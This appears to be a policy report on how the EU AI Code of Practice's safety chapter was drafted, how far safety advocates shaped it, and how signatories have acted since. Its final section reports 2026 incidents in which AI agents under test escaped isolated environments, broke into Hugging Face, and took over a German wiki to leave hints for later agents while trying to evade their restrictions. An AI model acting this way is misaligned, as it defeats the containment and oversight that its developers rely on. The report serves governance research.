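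The final version of the exemption is broader. The new model no longer has to derive from the older one. The older one also need not have gone through the process if it was on the market before the chapter came out, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. But the comparison is stricter, since the new model must score no higher than the older one on tests of the dangerous capability in question as well as on general tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A company's new flagship normally beats its predecessors, so it shouldn't qualify. The exemption will be more useful to companies some way behind the frontier, which can compare a new model with one of their own from early 2025 that no outsider ever tested.

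Outside checks also became narrower. The first draft raised the possibility that outsiders would review a company's framework and reports, and the third called for outside "systemic risk assessments", of which model tests were one part. The final text requires only the tests, so no outsider except the AI Office has to check whether the company's conclusion follows from the results.

### Security against thieves and insiders

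The third draft set its minimum security standard at SL3, one of the levels RAND uses to grade the security of AI companies. SL3 should stop well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, including insiders. The final text replaces SL3 with a "Security Goal" that the company writes itself. The goal must cover insiders and an outside team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing hacking infrastructure, but no prior access to the company.

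Campos considered this SL3 in all but name, which seems right as a description of the attacker. But the final text lost other parts of the third draft, which had also committed companies to reaching the higher levels SL4 or SL5, as its measures specified, and had covered training code and "algorithmic insights" as well as the model. The final text's specific protections for unreleased technology concern model parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. Stealing the method for building the next model could do as much damage as stealing its parameters. The final text also exempts any model weaker than one that people can already download, which makes sense because stealing it would add little.

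The chapter requires protection against insiders, which goes further than at least one leading company was willing to go. According to Campos, Anthropic removed this protection from one of its own security standards ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk. Campos suspected that protecting against insiders had also proved harder than expected. For signatories, insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Few people outside the safety organisations would have thought to include that threat in a security rule.

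### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

In the model report, a company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also supply its relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can check the company's interpretation of the results. When someone at Campos's talk asked how anyone would know that the samples were random, he conceded that there was no direct check but said that a company that cheated systematically would probably be caught. The AI Office can also ask for more samples. It gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

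Under the first draft, the AI Office would have received the report before the decision it supported, in particular the decision to release a model. It now gets the report by the day of release, or, if it considers the company to be acting in good faith, it may get only an interim version then and the full one up to 15 working days later. The interim version must give the company's reasons for going ahead but can leave out the detailed test results, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results. This is still an improvement on what Campos described, when Google released Gemini 2.5 long before its model card and OpenAI did much the same with an early product based on o3.

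The first draft required companies to repeat their risk assessment at least every six months. The chairs removed this fixed cycle in the third draft to avoid unnecessary work. The final text again requires a company to update the report every six months for its most capable models, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe.

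The public lost more access to information than the regulator did. The first draft would have had companies publish their frameworks and reports with sensitive parts removed. Now they have to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Papadatos wrote that companies must publish summaries, but didn't mention this condition. Campos doubted that the summaries would include risk estimates, and was unsure whether they would include outside testers' findings. Researchers who want to check a company's reasoning will often have to trust that the AI Office has done so. But several companies had published no safety framework by July 2025, so even a summary from them would be an improvement.

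### Incidents and near misses

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The time limit runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of the resolution. The first draft had no deadlines. According to Campos, the industry was doing hardly any incident reporting, apart from a voluntary scheme that one industry body had announced.

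The final text weakened the rules on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under the first draft, companies would have set up processes to report these to the AI Office as well. In the final text, a company has to consider them in its own assessments but reports them only as background to a serious incident that did happen. Because catastrophes are rare, near misses would have supplied most of the evidence about how they might happen. Campos argued for such reports using the example of aviation, where engineers had concentrated on mechanical faults until accident data showed that most failures came from people.

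### Whistleblowers

Campos considered the loss of whistleblower protection one of the chapter's biggest failures. He said it "died in the last draft" after surviving the first three, and guessed that a large company had pushed for the cut.

The final text supports his claim about the commitment but not his claim about the wording. In the third draft, companies committed to not retaliating against any worker who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or a national authority. They would also have reminded workers every year of an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed. The final Commitment 8 has no such promise. It obliges signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists example indicators, which include informing workers every year of the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who go to the authorities. It describes retaliation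 in more detail than the draft did, covering demotion, legal action and hostile working conditions. But a company can cite other indicators, such as anonymous staff surveys, to argue that its culture is healthy.

The chapter preserves whatever protection whistleblowers have under the EU's whistleblower directive, but the chairs evidently did not think that was enough. In the statement they published with the final text, they described whistleblower protection as a legal gap and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel.

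The rest of Commitment 8 was a gain, and Campos said it surprised him more than any other part because it went so far beyond company practice. A signatory can meet it by making a board committee responsible for overseeing systemic risk and assigning the monitoring of that risk to an executive who does not also run research or products. Internal auditors report to the board on whether the system works. Banks and airlines have long had similar arrangements.

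### Models that stay inside the company

Papadatos called internal models a crucial gap. He argued that the AI Act covers only models placed on the EU market, so the code does not apply to a model that a company trains and uses only for its own AI research. Loss of control could begin with such a model, since it may have few safeguards and work directly on its successors.

The final text covers more of what companies do internally than this suggests. A framework must take account of the models a company is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", and the glossary defines use to include use by the signatory itself. The rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks applies to development and use as well as release. Companies must run lighter tests at set points during development and protect unreleased parameters from theft. The model report must cover how the company has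 used the model to develop, oversee or test other models.

How much of this applies depends on what the company does with the model:

| Model | Position under the code |
|---|---|
| Internal version of a released model, for example without safeguards | Covered, because "model" includes the versions that together create the risk |
| Used internally first, released later | Covered during development, but the full assessment and the model report are due only at release |
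| Never released | Probably outside, because the Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market |

Papadatos is therefore right about the third case, the one he described. A signatory could still find the wording awkward, since it has promised a framework that takes account of the models it uses. But the code is a way of complying with the Act, so it can't easily create duties for models the Act doesn't cover. The third draft explicitly covered only models within the Act's scope.

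In the second case the rules apply but the regulator sees little. A company could use a powerful model for months to speed up its own research before it has to send the AI Office a report on it. The company must notify the AI Office that the model exists, and the office can read the company's framework, but neither will show what the tests found. The first draft called for reports on every such model a company developed, at suitable points during development. The AI Office would have received each report before the decision it supported. The third draft reduced this to one report for each model placed on the market, and the final text kept that limit.

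Companies also have more freedom over when to test. In the third draft, they had to set milestones before training started, for example at every two- to fourfold increase in computing power. At each milestone, they had to check whether the model might reach a tier with inadequate safeguards before the next milestone. The final text leaves them to choose and justify their own "trigger points".

### Four requests

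An open letter signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others asked for mandatory independent checks, more time before release, clear safety thresholds and a way to handle unforeseen risks. Advocates wanted other things too, but these four are specific enough to compare with the final text.

| Request | What the final text provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory independent checks | Outside testing before release, with two exceptions; no outside review of the company's conclusions | Mostly met |
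| More time before release | About 20 working days for testers; no period for the AI Office to study the full report | Half met |
| Clear safety thresholds | Measurable tiers that each company sets for itself | Half met |
| A way to handle unforeseen risks | Open-ended testing, a search for risks beyond the four, and updates when circumstances change | Mostly met |

The first result depends on how companies use the exemption for similar models. The request is effectively met if they apply the exemption only to smaller versions of a tested flagship, but not if they use it to release a series of untested models by citing their similarity to one they launched before July 2025.

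Testers did better than the regulator on timing. The chapter gives twenty working days as an example of an appropriate period, so a company can defend a shorter one, but testers can cite the figure when they negotiate. The AI Office has no such period, so it may learn of a problem only after the model is on sale. It would then have to seek changes or a withdrawal, which is harder than delaying a launch.

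Thresholds are the chapter's most serious shortfall, because other parts depend on them. Outside testers can show that a model has reached a tier, and the company must then apply the safeguards it has promised. But if the company set the tier too high, it can follow every procedure in the chapter and still release a dangerous model. The AI Office is then the only check, and it has to challenge the company's justification without a common standard to judge it by.

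For unforeseen risks, signatories must test in an open-ended way for unexpected behaviour and reopen their assessment when new capabilities or incidents undermine it. These requirements cover surprises in a particular model, but they don't help if the chapter's own categories go out of date. The chairs therefore asked the Commission for regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. The request is in their accompanying statement, so it binds neither signatories nor the Commission.

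## How much of the text the safety organisations caused

The final text did much of what the open letter asked, but that alone does not show that the safety organisations caused those provisions. An organisation caused a provision to the extent that the provision would have been missing or weaker without its work.

Before the code came out, SaferAI had published a method for managing AI risk that combined AI companies' practice with that of older industries. The safety chapter follows a similar cycle, and Campos says the code largely improves on SaferAI's version. This similarity doesn't show that the chairs got the cycle from SaferAI, because both could have drawn on the same tradition. The chairs wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that their main aim for these measures was to match existing risk-management standards, and Campos himself points out that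 the chemical, aviation and nuclear industries all work in much the same steps.

Better evidence would be a change that followed a distinctive request, reversed something the chairs had already written and had no other obvious source. The chairs documented one change that comes close. Their first draft required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report that they used for their own decisions. The chairs removed this requirement after some respondents objected that it was onerous and that legal departments might start demanding strict approval before staff could research a risk. Written comments could therefore change the text, but this change eased the burden on companies, and the chairs didn't say who had asked for it.

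### Five explanations

Persuasion by advocates is one of five plausible explanations for the safety chapter's contents, and several can apply to the same provision.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act already required it | The provision restates Article 55 | True of risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and security, but not of risk tiers or outside evaluators |
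| Companies already did it | Company policies contained it before the first draft | Most measures had precedents, but no company did everything |
| The AI Office wanted a strong text | Officials pushed for measures that the chairs or providers resisted | No public example |
| The chairs shared the safety field's views | The provision was in the first draft and survived opposition | True of much of the chapter |
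| Advocates persuaded the drafters | A change followed a distinctive request and reversed earlier text | Outside evaluation is the best candidate |

The Act and existing company practice would have produced some kind of safety chapter whoever wrote it. Safety organisations can take credit only for how demanding its rules on risk assessment and incident reporting are, not for their inclusion.

The evidence on the AI Office is mixed, but it suggests that the office wanted a credible code that companies would sign rather than the strictest text it could get. In spring 2025 it was preparing a €9.08 million tender for help with assessing models, and one of the six lots covered loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. This suggests that officials took the risk seriously, although they may have copied the list of risks from the chairs' drafts.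 An AI Office official told Euronews that it was important for companies to sign, and the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had promised in February that the code would create no "extra burden". In their statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that they had repeatedly told the AI Office they were drafting for only 5 to 15 providers, and they pressed the Commission to keep the rules that narrow.

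However, the AI Office chose the chairs, and that choice may have helped the safety organisations more than anything its officials did later.

### The nine chairs

The roles below are as the European Commission listed them in the first draft, and the backgrounds come mainly from Campos's talk.

| Name | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | Professor in Austria who works on evaluating AI models |
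| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Researcher at the AI Governance Initiative in Oxford |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Early member of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical measures | Computer scientist who led an international scientific report on AI safety |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical measures | Works on AI risk management in Germany |
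| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical measures | Co-founder of the UK institute |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, company governance | Former member of the European Parliament, technology policy fellow at Stanford |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, company governance | Researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, company governance | Doctoral researcher at Stanford on related topics |

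Campos described all nine as experts in AI risk management. That description fits Schaake less well, because her career has been in politics and technology policy, but most of the others had already worked on the safety of advanced AI or on how to govern it.

Some of the chairs came from the same institutions as the advocates. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists Amin Oueslati's affiliations as The Future Society and the Oxford initiative where Ziosi works. It also cites a 2022 study that Anderljung co-wrote at GovAI on how EU rules might affect the global AI market. These links mean that some of the chairs knew the field's arguments before any advocate sent in a comment, though they don't prove that anyone coordinated.

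The field's research could reach the text without any lobbying. For example, the second draft listed the considerations the chairs had used to decide which risks every company must assess. One was whether major international reports recognised the risk, and the four documents named as examples included the interim version of the report that Bengio had led.

Appointing these nine people probably mattered more than the hundreds of written comments. The chairs began work in October 2024 and published the first draft, which was the first text participants could comment on, in mid-November. That draft already contained safety frameworks, risk tiers, model reports, board responsibility and outside testing. It also made "support and growth of the AI safety ecosystem" one of six drafting principles. Commenters had to argue for changes to a structure the chairs had chosen, and the chairs could reject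 those changes.

The effect of any one appointment is harder to judge. Campos notes that few people know much about advanced AI and even fewer know about managing its risks. If the AI Office was set on hiring from that small group, someone with similar views would have replaced any chair who declined. In that case, having such a group to hire from mattered more than which of its members were chosen. Safety funders helped to build the group, but so did universities and the British government, whose institute supplied two of the nine.

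The middle estimate of the time the field spent is fourteen years, including three years of the chairs' time. Anyone who credits the field with the chairs' influence has to count those three years as well. Either way, no safety organisation can claim to have placed the chairs, and they were free to ignore their former colleagues.

### What the companies had

Providers had their first separate workshop on 23 October 2024 (European Commission, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024), three weeks before the first draft came out. By Campos's total, more than ten others were held or planned in the same format during the drafting period.

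Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated this access using insider interviews and leaked lobby papers. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees. The European Commission had promised to share workshop minutes with all participants, but the investigators' sources said it didn't. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said officials told attendees there that only minor changes were still possible. In the ordinary meetings, participants had to submit questions beforehand and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten.

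The two groups concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission maintained that everyone had equal opportunities to take part, which is hard to reconcile with its decision to hold separate workshops. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was less critical than the two groups and called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the Act hadn't obliged the AI Office to include civil society.

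Google's complaint that other stakeholders outnumbered model developers had some support from outside the industry. Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, put industry at roughly 20% of participants. She warned early in 2025 that a code written against the companies would have no legitimacy. But the chairs didn't decide the text by majority vote, and only providers had the power to refuse to sign it. One civil society representative told the investigators that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

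Nemitz and Oueslati made a similar argument in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), ten days before the code was published. They wrote that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They also argued that some people in the EU had come to treat signatures as the measure of the code's success, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced in February that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz is a former Commission director. Oueslati's employer, The Future Society, was one of the organisations trying to influence the code, so the article was part of the lobbying.

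The investigation's best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The request was specific and came before the change, which reversed what the chairs had written in the first two drafts. No safety organisation has published equally strong evidence that it caused a change to the text.

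Even so, this evidence isn't proof, because the chairs may have decided on legal grounds that discrimination didn't fit the Act's definition of a systemic risk. Also, Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, and it quoted staff from two safety organisations alongside its anonymous sources.

Opponents of the change had powerful allies. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including its rapporteur Brando Benifei, wrote to Virkkunen that the drafts were watering down the Act. Civil society groups also sent her an open letter, but assessing discrimination risks stayed optional. If lawmakers who had negotiated the Act couldn't reverse a change, written comments from small think tanks probably seldom did.

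The investigators' sources said that the consultancies supporting the drafting reviewed or summarised written responses, so some comments may not have reached the chairs in full. Nobody has shown that a summary distorted a comment. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, was a Microsoft partner. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory raised the matter with the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

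The process was also hard on small groups in other ways. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised its openness but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. The technical knowledge was probably less of a barrier for safety organisations than for rights groups, because safety organisations employ people who work on model testing.

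### Losses that didn't happen

Comparing drafts can hide what advocates achieved. Suppose a measure starts at 6 out of 10 for strength. Company pressure alone would have cut it to 3, but pressure from advocates keeps it at 5. A reader who compares the first and last drafts sees the one-point loss but not the two points the advocates saved.

Some participants stayed for this reason. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let officials "rubber stamp" the process, but that leaving risked lower minimum standards. Reporters Without Borders did leave, but its main concern was reliable information, which few other participants prioritised. Its departure is therefore not evidence of what would have happened to the safety chapter if the safety organisations had left too.

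The safety organisations can claim only limited credit for protecting the text. The commitment to protect whistleblowers, the SL3 security standard and the outside review of companies' conclusions all disappeared in the last round. An organisation can say of any defeat that it would have come sooner or been worse without its work, so that defence can never be proved wrong.

One late change, the requirement to model risks, is more informative. The chairs added it after comments had closed, when the companies reportedly had privileged access to the text, so the companies evidently didn't control the last round completely. The chairs may have decided on their own to require modelling, or comments on the third draft may have convinced them, but no public evidence makes the comments the more likely explanation.

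### Outside evaluation

The rule on outside evaluators started strong, weakened and then recovered, so it is the best place to look for the advocates' influence.

The chairs proposed testing by independent experts in the first draft, but they were unsure about the details. They asked participants when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and who would count as a suitable evaluator in such a young industry.

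Several industry representatives objected that compulsory outside assessment was too burdensome, unfeasible and beyond the scope of the Act. According to CSIS, the second draft narrowed the requirement to certain cases, and the chairs made clear that it wasn't a system of advance approval. Caroli reported that the "long-termist" organisations, her term for roughly the groups this report calls safety organisations, still wanted outside assessment to be mandatory. In March the third draft made it the default, and the final text kept that default for testing.

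The safety organisations said before the third draft that they wanted the measure on outside evaluators. Companies had opposed it, with visible success. The chairs then moved back towards the safety organisations' position. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, so the law didn't require the chairs to do this.

Nobody outside the drafting can show why the chairs restored the rule. They had originally proposed outside testing, so they may have used the second draft to try a compromise and then returned to their own preference. According to Caroli, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supported mandatory assessment, which would have made it harder for other companies to call the idea unworkable. A nonprofit source told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The chairs may therefore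 have been able to restore the rule without risking many signatures.

Advocates could well have been decisive here. A reasonable estimate is that they caused between 10% and 50% of the change from the second draft's rule to the final one.

### Loss of control as a mandatory risk

Every draft listed loss of control as a mandatory risk. The second draft renamed it "loss of human oversight" and added automated AI research and examples such as models that evade oversight or deceive people. The final text restored the original name.

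Loss of control was already among the risks in the first draft, so comments on the drafts can't have put it there. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) states that the chairs drew on the summer consultation, so advocates could have influenced the first draft through it. But the chairs had other reasons to include the risk. Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, already mentions problems of control among the risks of these models. Several companies covered the risk in their own frameworks, and Bengio is one of the best-known scientists to have warned about it.

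The recital can't fully explain why loss of control was kept, because it mentions discrimination too. Both risks were mandatory in the first two drafts, and only discrimination was dropped. Google and Microsoft had asked for discrimination to be dropped, but Corporate Europe Observatory's account of their papers mentions no such request for loss of control. Discrimination was also easier to attack on legal grounds. Loss of control may have survived only because no large company tried to remove it.

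The risk was there before advocates had a draft to comment on, and it had several other sources of support. It remains possible that someone tried to remove it in private and that advocates stopped them. Safety organisations may also have helped to get the wording into the recital when lawmakers were negotiating the Act. That would be an achievement, but the cost estimate for the code leaves out this earlier work. For work on the code itself, a share between nothing and 10% seems fair.

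### A judgement of the advocates' share

These figures are judgements, and someone else could read the same evidence differently. They cover only how far the safety chapter went beyond what the Act and existing company practice would have produced anyway. The baseline is a process with the same chairs and AI Office, but in which no safety organisation commented or lobbied between July 2024 and July 2025. Losses that advocates prevented count as much as gains.

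Most of the chapter looks more like the loss-of-control case than the outside-evaluation case, because its main elements were in the first draft and no known campaign by advocates saved them. If three quarters of the advance resembles the loss-of-control case, combining the shares for the two cases puts the advocates' overall share at about 3% to 20%. If only half does, the range is 5% to 30%. The advocates' share is therefore probably between 3% and 30%, with about 15% as a central guess.

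Counting the chairs as part of the safety field raises the estimate considerably. If the chairs' own choices account for half of the advance, and replacements would have made between one third and two thirds of the same choices, the chairs add roughly 17 to 33 percentage points, for a total of about 20% to 60%. The assumption about replacements matters most, and it depends on whom else the AI Office was considering, which the Office hasn't disclosed.

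The AI Office could narrow the range before the chairs' confidentiality ends in 2030 by publishing the written comments. Anyone could then check whether a safety organisation's wording appeared in the next draft and whether a company or university had suggested the same thing.

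## What companies have done since signing

The safety chapter reduces risk only if the companies that signed it work differently as a result. Since August 2025, several of them have published new safety documents. In 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, which led to the first real use of the rules on serious incidents. California's AI safety law came in over the same period, so a company that changed its practice after signing the code may have done so because of that law.

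### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that the first list of signatories had about 26 names on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies for the whole code and xAI for the safety chapter alone. Accexible, the first name on an earlier copy of the list, was no longer on it. It is unclear whether the missing companies withdrew or the Commission removed them.

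These losses hardly matter for catastrophic risk, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are all still on the list. The total of 21 doesn't mean much either, because many of those companies probably have no obligations under the safety chapter if, as Farrell and Emborg estimate, only 5 to 15 companies worldwide provide models with systemic risk. The European Commission lets companies without such models sign the chapter anyway.

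xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its choice to leave out the copyright chapter fits the report from Corporate Europe Observatory's nonprofit source that companies fought hardest over copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. Campos said in August 2025 that Meta had added a notice to its model downloads telling people not to deploy the model in the EU, and that he didn't expect the AI Office to accept this as compliance. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

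Signatories face lighter scrutiny and possibly smaller fines, and they have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the code. A company could sign for these benefits without intending to change much.

### New safety frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares leading developers' frameworks with the code. xAI's framework is dated 20 August 2025, three weeks after the company announced it would sign, and the third version of Google DeepMind's is dated 22 September. A new framework is weak evidence that the code had an effect unless its contents point to the code. Meta, which never signed, dated a new version of its own framework 14 July, and many companies had already agreed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to publish frameworks of this kind.

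METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) seems to do so. It uses the code's four risks and is written in the first person plural, but it is not a company's policy, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer. METR drafted a version in April 2025 from the third draft of the code and updated it in August to match the final text. In November, METR added the requirements of California's law, a section on reports about models used inside the company, and a key showing which clauses come from the code, which from California's law and which from neither.

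METR also strengthened its disclaimer. In August, it wrote that the example did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. In November, it wrote that it did not believe the example was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. METR helped draft the code, so this is an informed warning that a company could copy a text designed around the code's requirements and still not be safe. The example is still useful for comparison because it shows how specific a company could be.

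### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of its safety framework under the code and the framework that California requires. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026, ten months after the first signatures and two months before fines became possible (OpenAI, 2026). The company kept its older Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

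OpenAI's new document covers all four of the code's risks. According to Papadatos, no company's framework fully did so in July 2025. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of them: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For manipulation, it gives no such estimates, sets no risk tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing before release. That may be true, but the code asks for both an assessment before release and a tier above the model's current level.

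OpenAI sets three tiers for each of the other three risks and defines them mostly in words. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. METR's example of a cyber threshold is easier to check, because a model crosses it when it solves, half the time, challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. An outsider cannot tell from OpenAI's public text which test score would put a model in a given cyber tier, although OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable. The AI Office may be able to, since it receives the full framework. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

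OpenAI's commitment to outside testing is weaker than the code's. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the code normally requires outside testing before release. Of all the code's rules, this is the one safety organisations have the best claim to have influenced. OpenAI does use outside testers. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network of external experts who try to make the company's models misbehave, and its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI. But it says OpenAI has used outside testing "for years", so little of this can be credited to the code.

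The same problem affects several other items. OpenAI already published system cards, which are its reports on new models. It also already published rules for how its models should behave, which Campos had considered one of the code's most significant new requirements. For security, OpenAI relies partly on certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which business customers commonly ask suppliers for whether or not a regulator does.

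Responsibility for risk has changed more visibly. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the official provider of its most advanced models in the EU, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". American executives will presumably still make the important decisions, and the framework doesn't explain how an Irish board could stop a release they wanted. It also doesn't name an executive responsible for each risk, although it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail. Campos noted that xAI's policy already made individuals responsible for particular risks, so the idea was not new to the industry.

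### California or the code

Some of the wording in OpenAI's framework comes from California's law and some from the code. The framework follows the law in counting a risk as severe if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, and in extending loss of control to acts by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. It follows the code in including manipulation as a risk, which California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out, and in requiring a decision every six months on whether to update a model report. OpenAI also copied the code's three exceptions to that update, and cites the relevant appendix for one of them. It promises to draw up a plan if its yearly review finds that it isn't following the code.

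OpenAI has therefore done the least work on the risk that the code most clearly added to the company's list. The code's influence on the other three risks is harder to separate from California's and from what OpenAI was already doing.

These documents are probably public more because of California's law than because of the code. Under the code, a company could have argued that no public summary was necessary, but the state law has no such exception. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and gave the Californian requirement as the reason. It describes the document as covering that law "and other regulatory requirements".

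Some evidence suggests that companies took the code seriously for its own sake. Campos said company representatives had told him the code was a much higher priority for them than voluntary promises such as those made in Seoul. His account is second-hand and dates from the weeks around the signing, when companies had good reason to sound keen, but it is consistent with how carefully OpenAI followed the code's procedural details.

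Small changes in copyright and transparency are easier to attribute to the code. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, has a form for complaints about the company's compliance with the code's copyright chapter, and only the code would explain such a form. The page also links to summaries of OpenAI's training data, but these would exist without the code because the AI Act requires them from every provider, whether or not it signed.

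### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document setting out its safeguards for more capable models. In the earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

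The code still binds Anthropic to something similar. If Anthropic judged a model's risks unacceptable, the code would not let it go ahead, whatever its position in a race and even if a rival was about to release something worse.

But Anthropic also sets its own limit of acceptable risk, and could raise it. It would have to justify the new limit to the AI Office, which could object, whereas it could rewrite its voluntary policy without asking anyone. The old pledge was stronger than the code in that it tied the pause to safeguards Anthropic had described in advance, but the code is stronger in that a regulator can question Anthropic about its promise. Anthropic could also withdraw its signature, though the AI Act would still require it to reduce systemic risks.

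Anthropic's change to its policy probably did not breach the code, because the company keeps its compliance framework separate and can revise one without the other. It describes the policy as its view of what best practice should be. OpenAI also separates its two frameworks in this way. To find out what these companies must do, people now have to read the compliance frameworks, because the companies can change their more ambitious documents whenever competition gets harder.

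Having a legal minimum may have made the voluntary pledge easier to drop, but there is no direct evidence for this, and competition is enough to explain the decision. Signing the code did not stop the company from loosening its voluntary promises.

### Breaches during tests

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability in what it called a highly isolated environment, but the models found a way onto the internet.

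Two more OpenAI incidents came to light within months, and the company dealt with the regulator differently each time:

| Incident | Report to the AI Office | Why the duty was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | The Commission confirmed a notification on 23 July | The model mainly responsible was never released |
| Takeover of a German wiki | The Commission confirmed a report by 7 September but not its date | No theft or measurable harm |
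| "RubyGems" incident | No formal report, though the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI | The law doesn't say exactly how serious an incident must be |

A Commission spokesperson praised OpenAI's cooperation after its cyber incident (EFE, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones, because of a gap in its coverage of models that stay inside a company. The case for a duty to report is stronger here because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. If the agents had run only on the other, unreleased model, OpenAI could have argued that the rules did not apply.

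If the duty applied, OpenAI seems to have met the code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, or come close to it. OpenAI notified the Commission within two days of its public statement, but the five days run from when the company first suspected its models were involved, which could have been before the statement.

The code was only part of the reason for that report. Without it, OpenAI would still have had to report the incident under Article 55 of the AI Act, but "without undue delay" rather than within five days, according to the wording quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence, and it was evidently alarmed, since it called the incident unprecedented. The EU rules do explain why OpenAI told the AI Office as well as others.

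The wiki incident reflects less well on OpenAI and on the code. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems stored results and left hints for later agents on a German developers' wiki. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some agents also tried to get round their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site. The agents had been posting for more than two weeks when OpenAI published its framework on 28 May, in which it said that it ran models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default".

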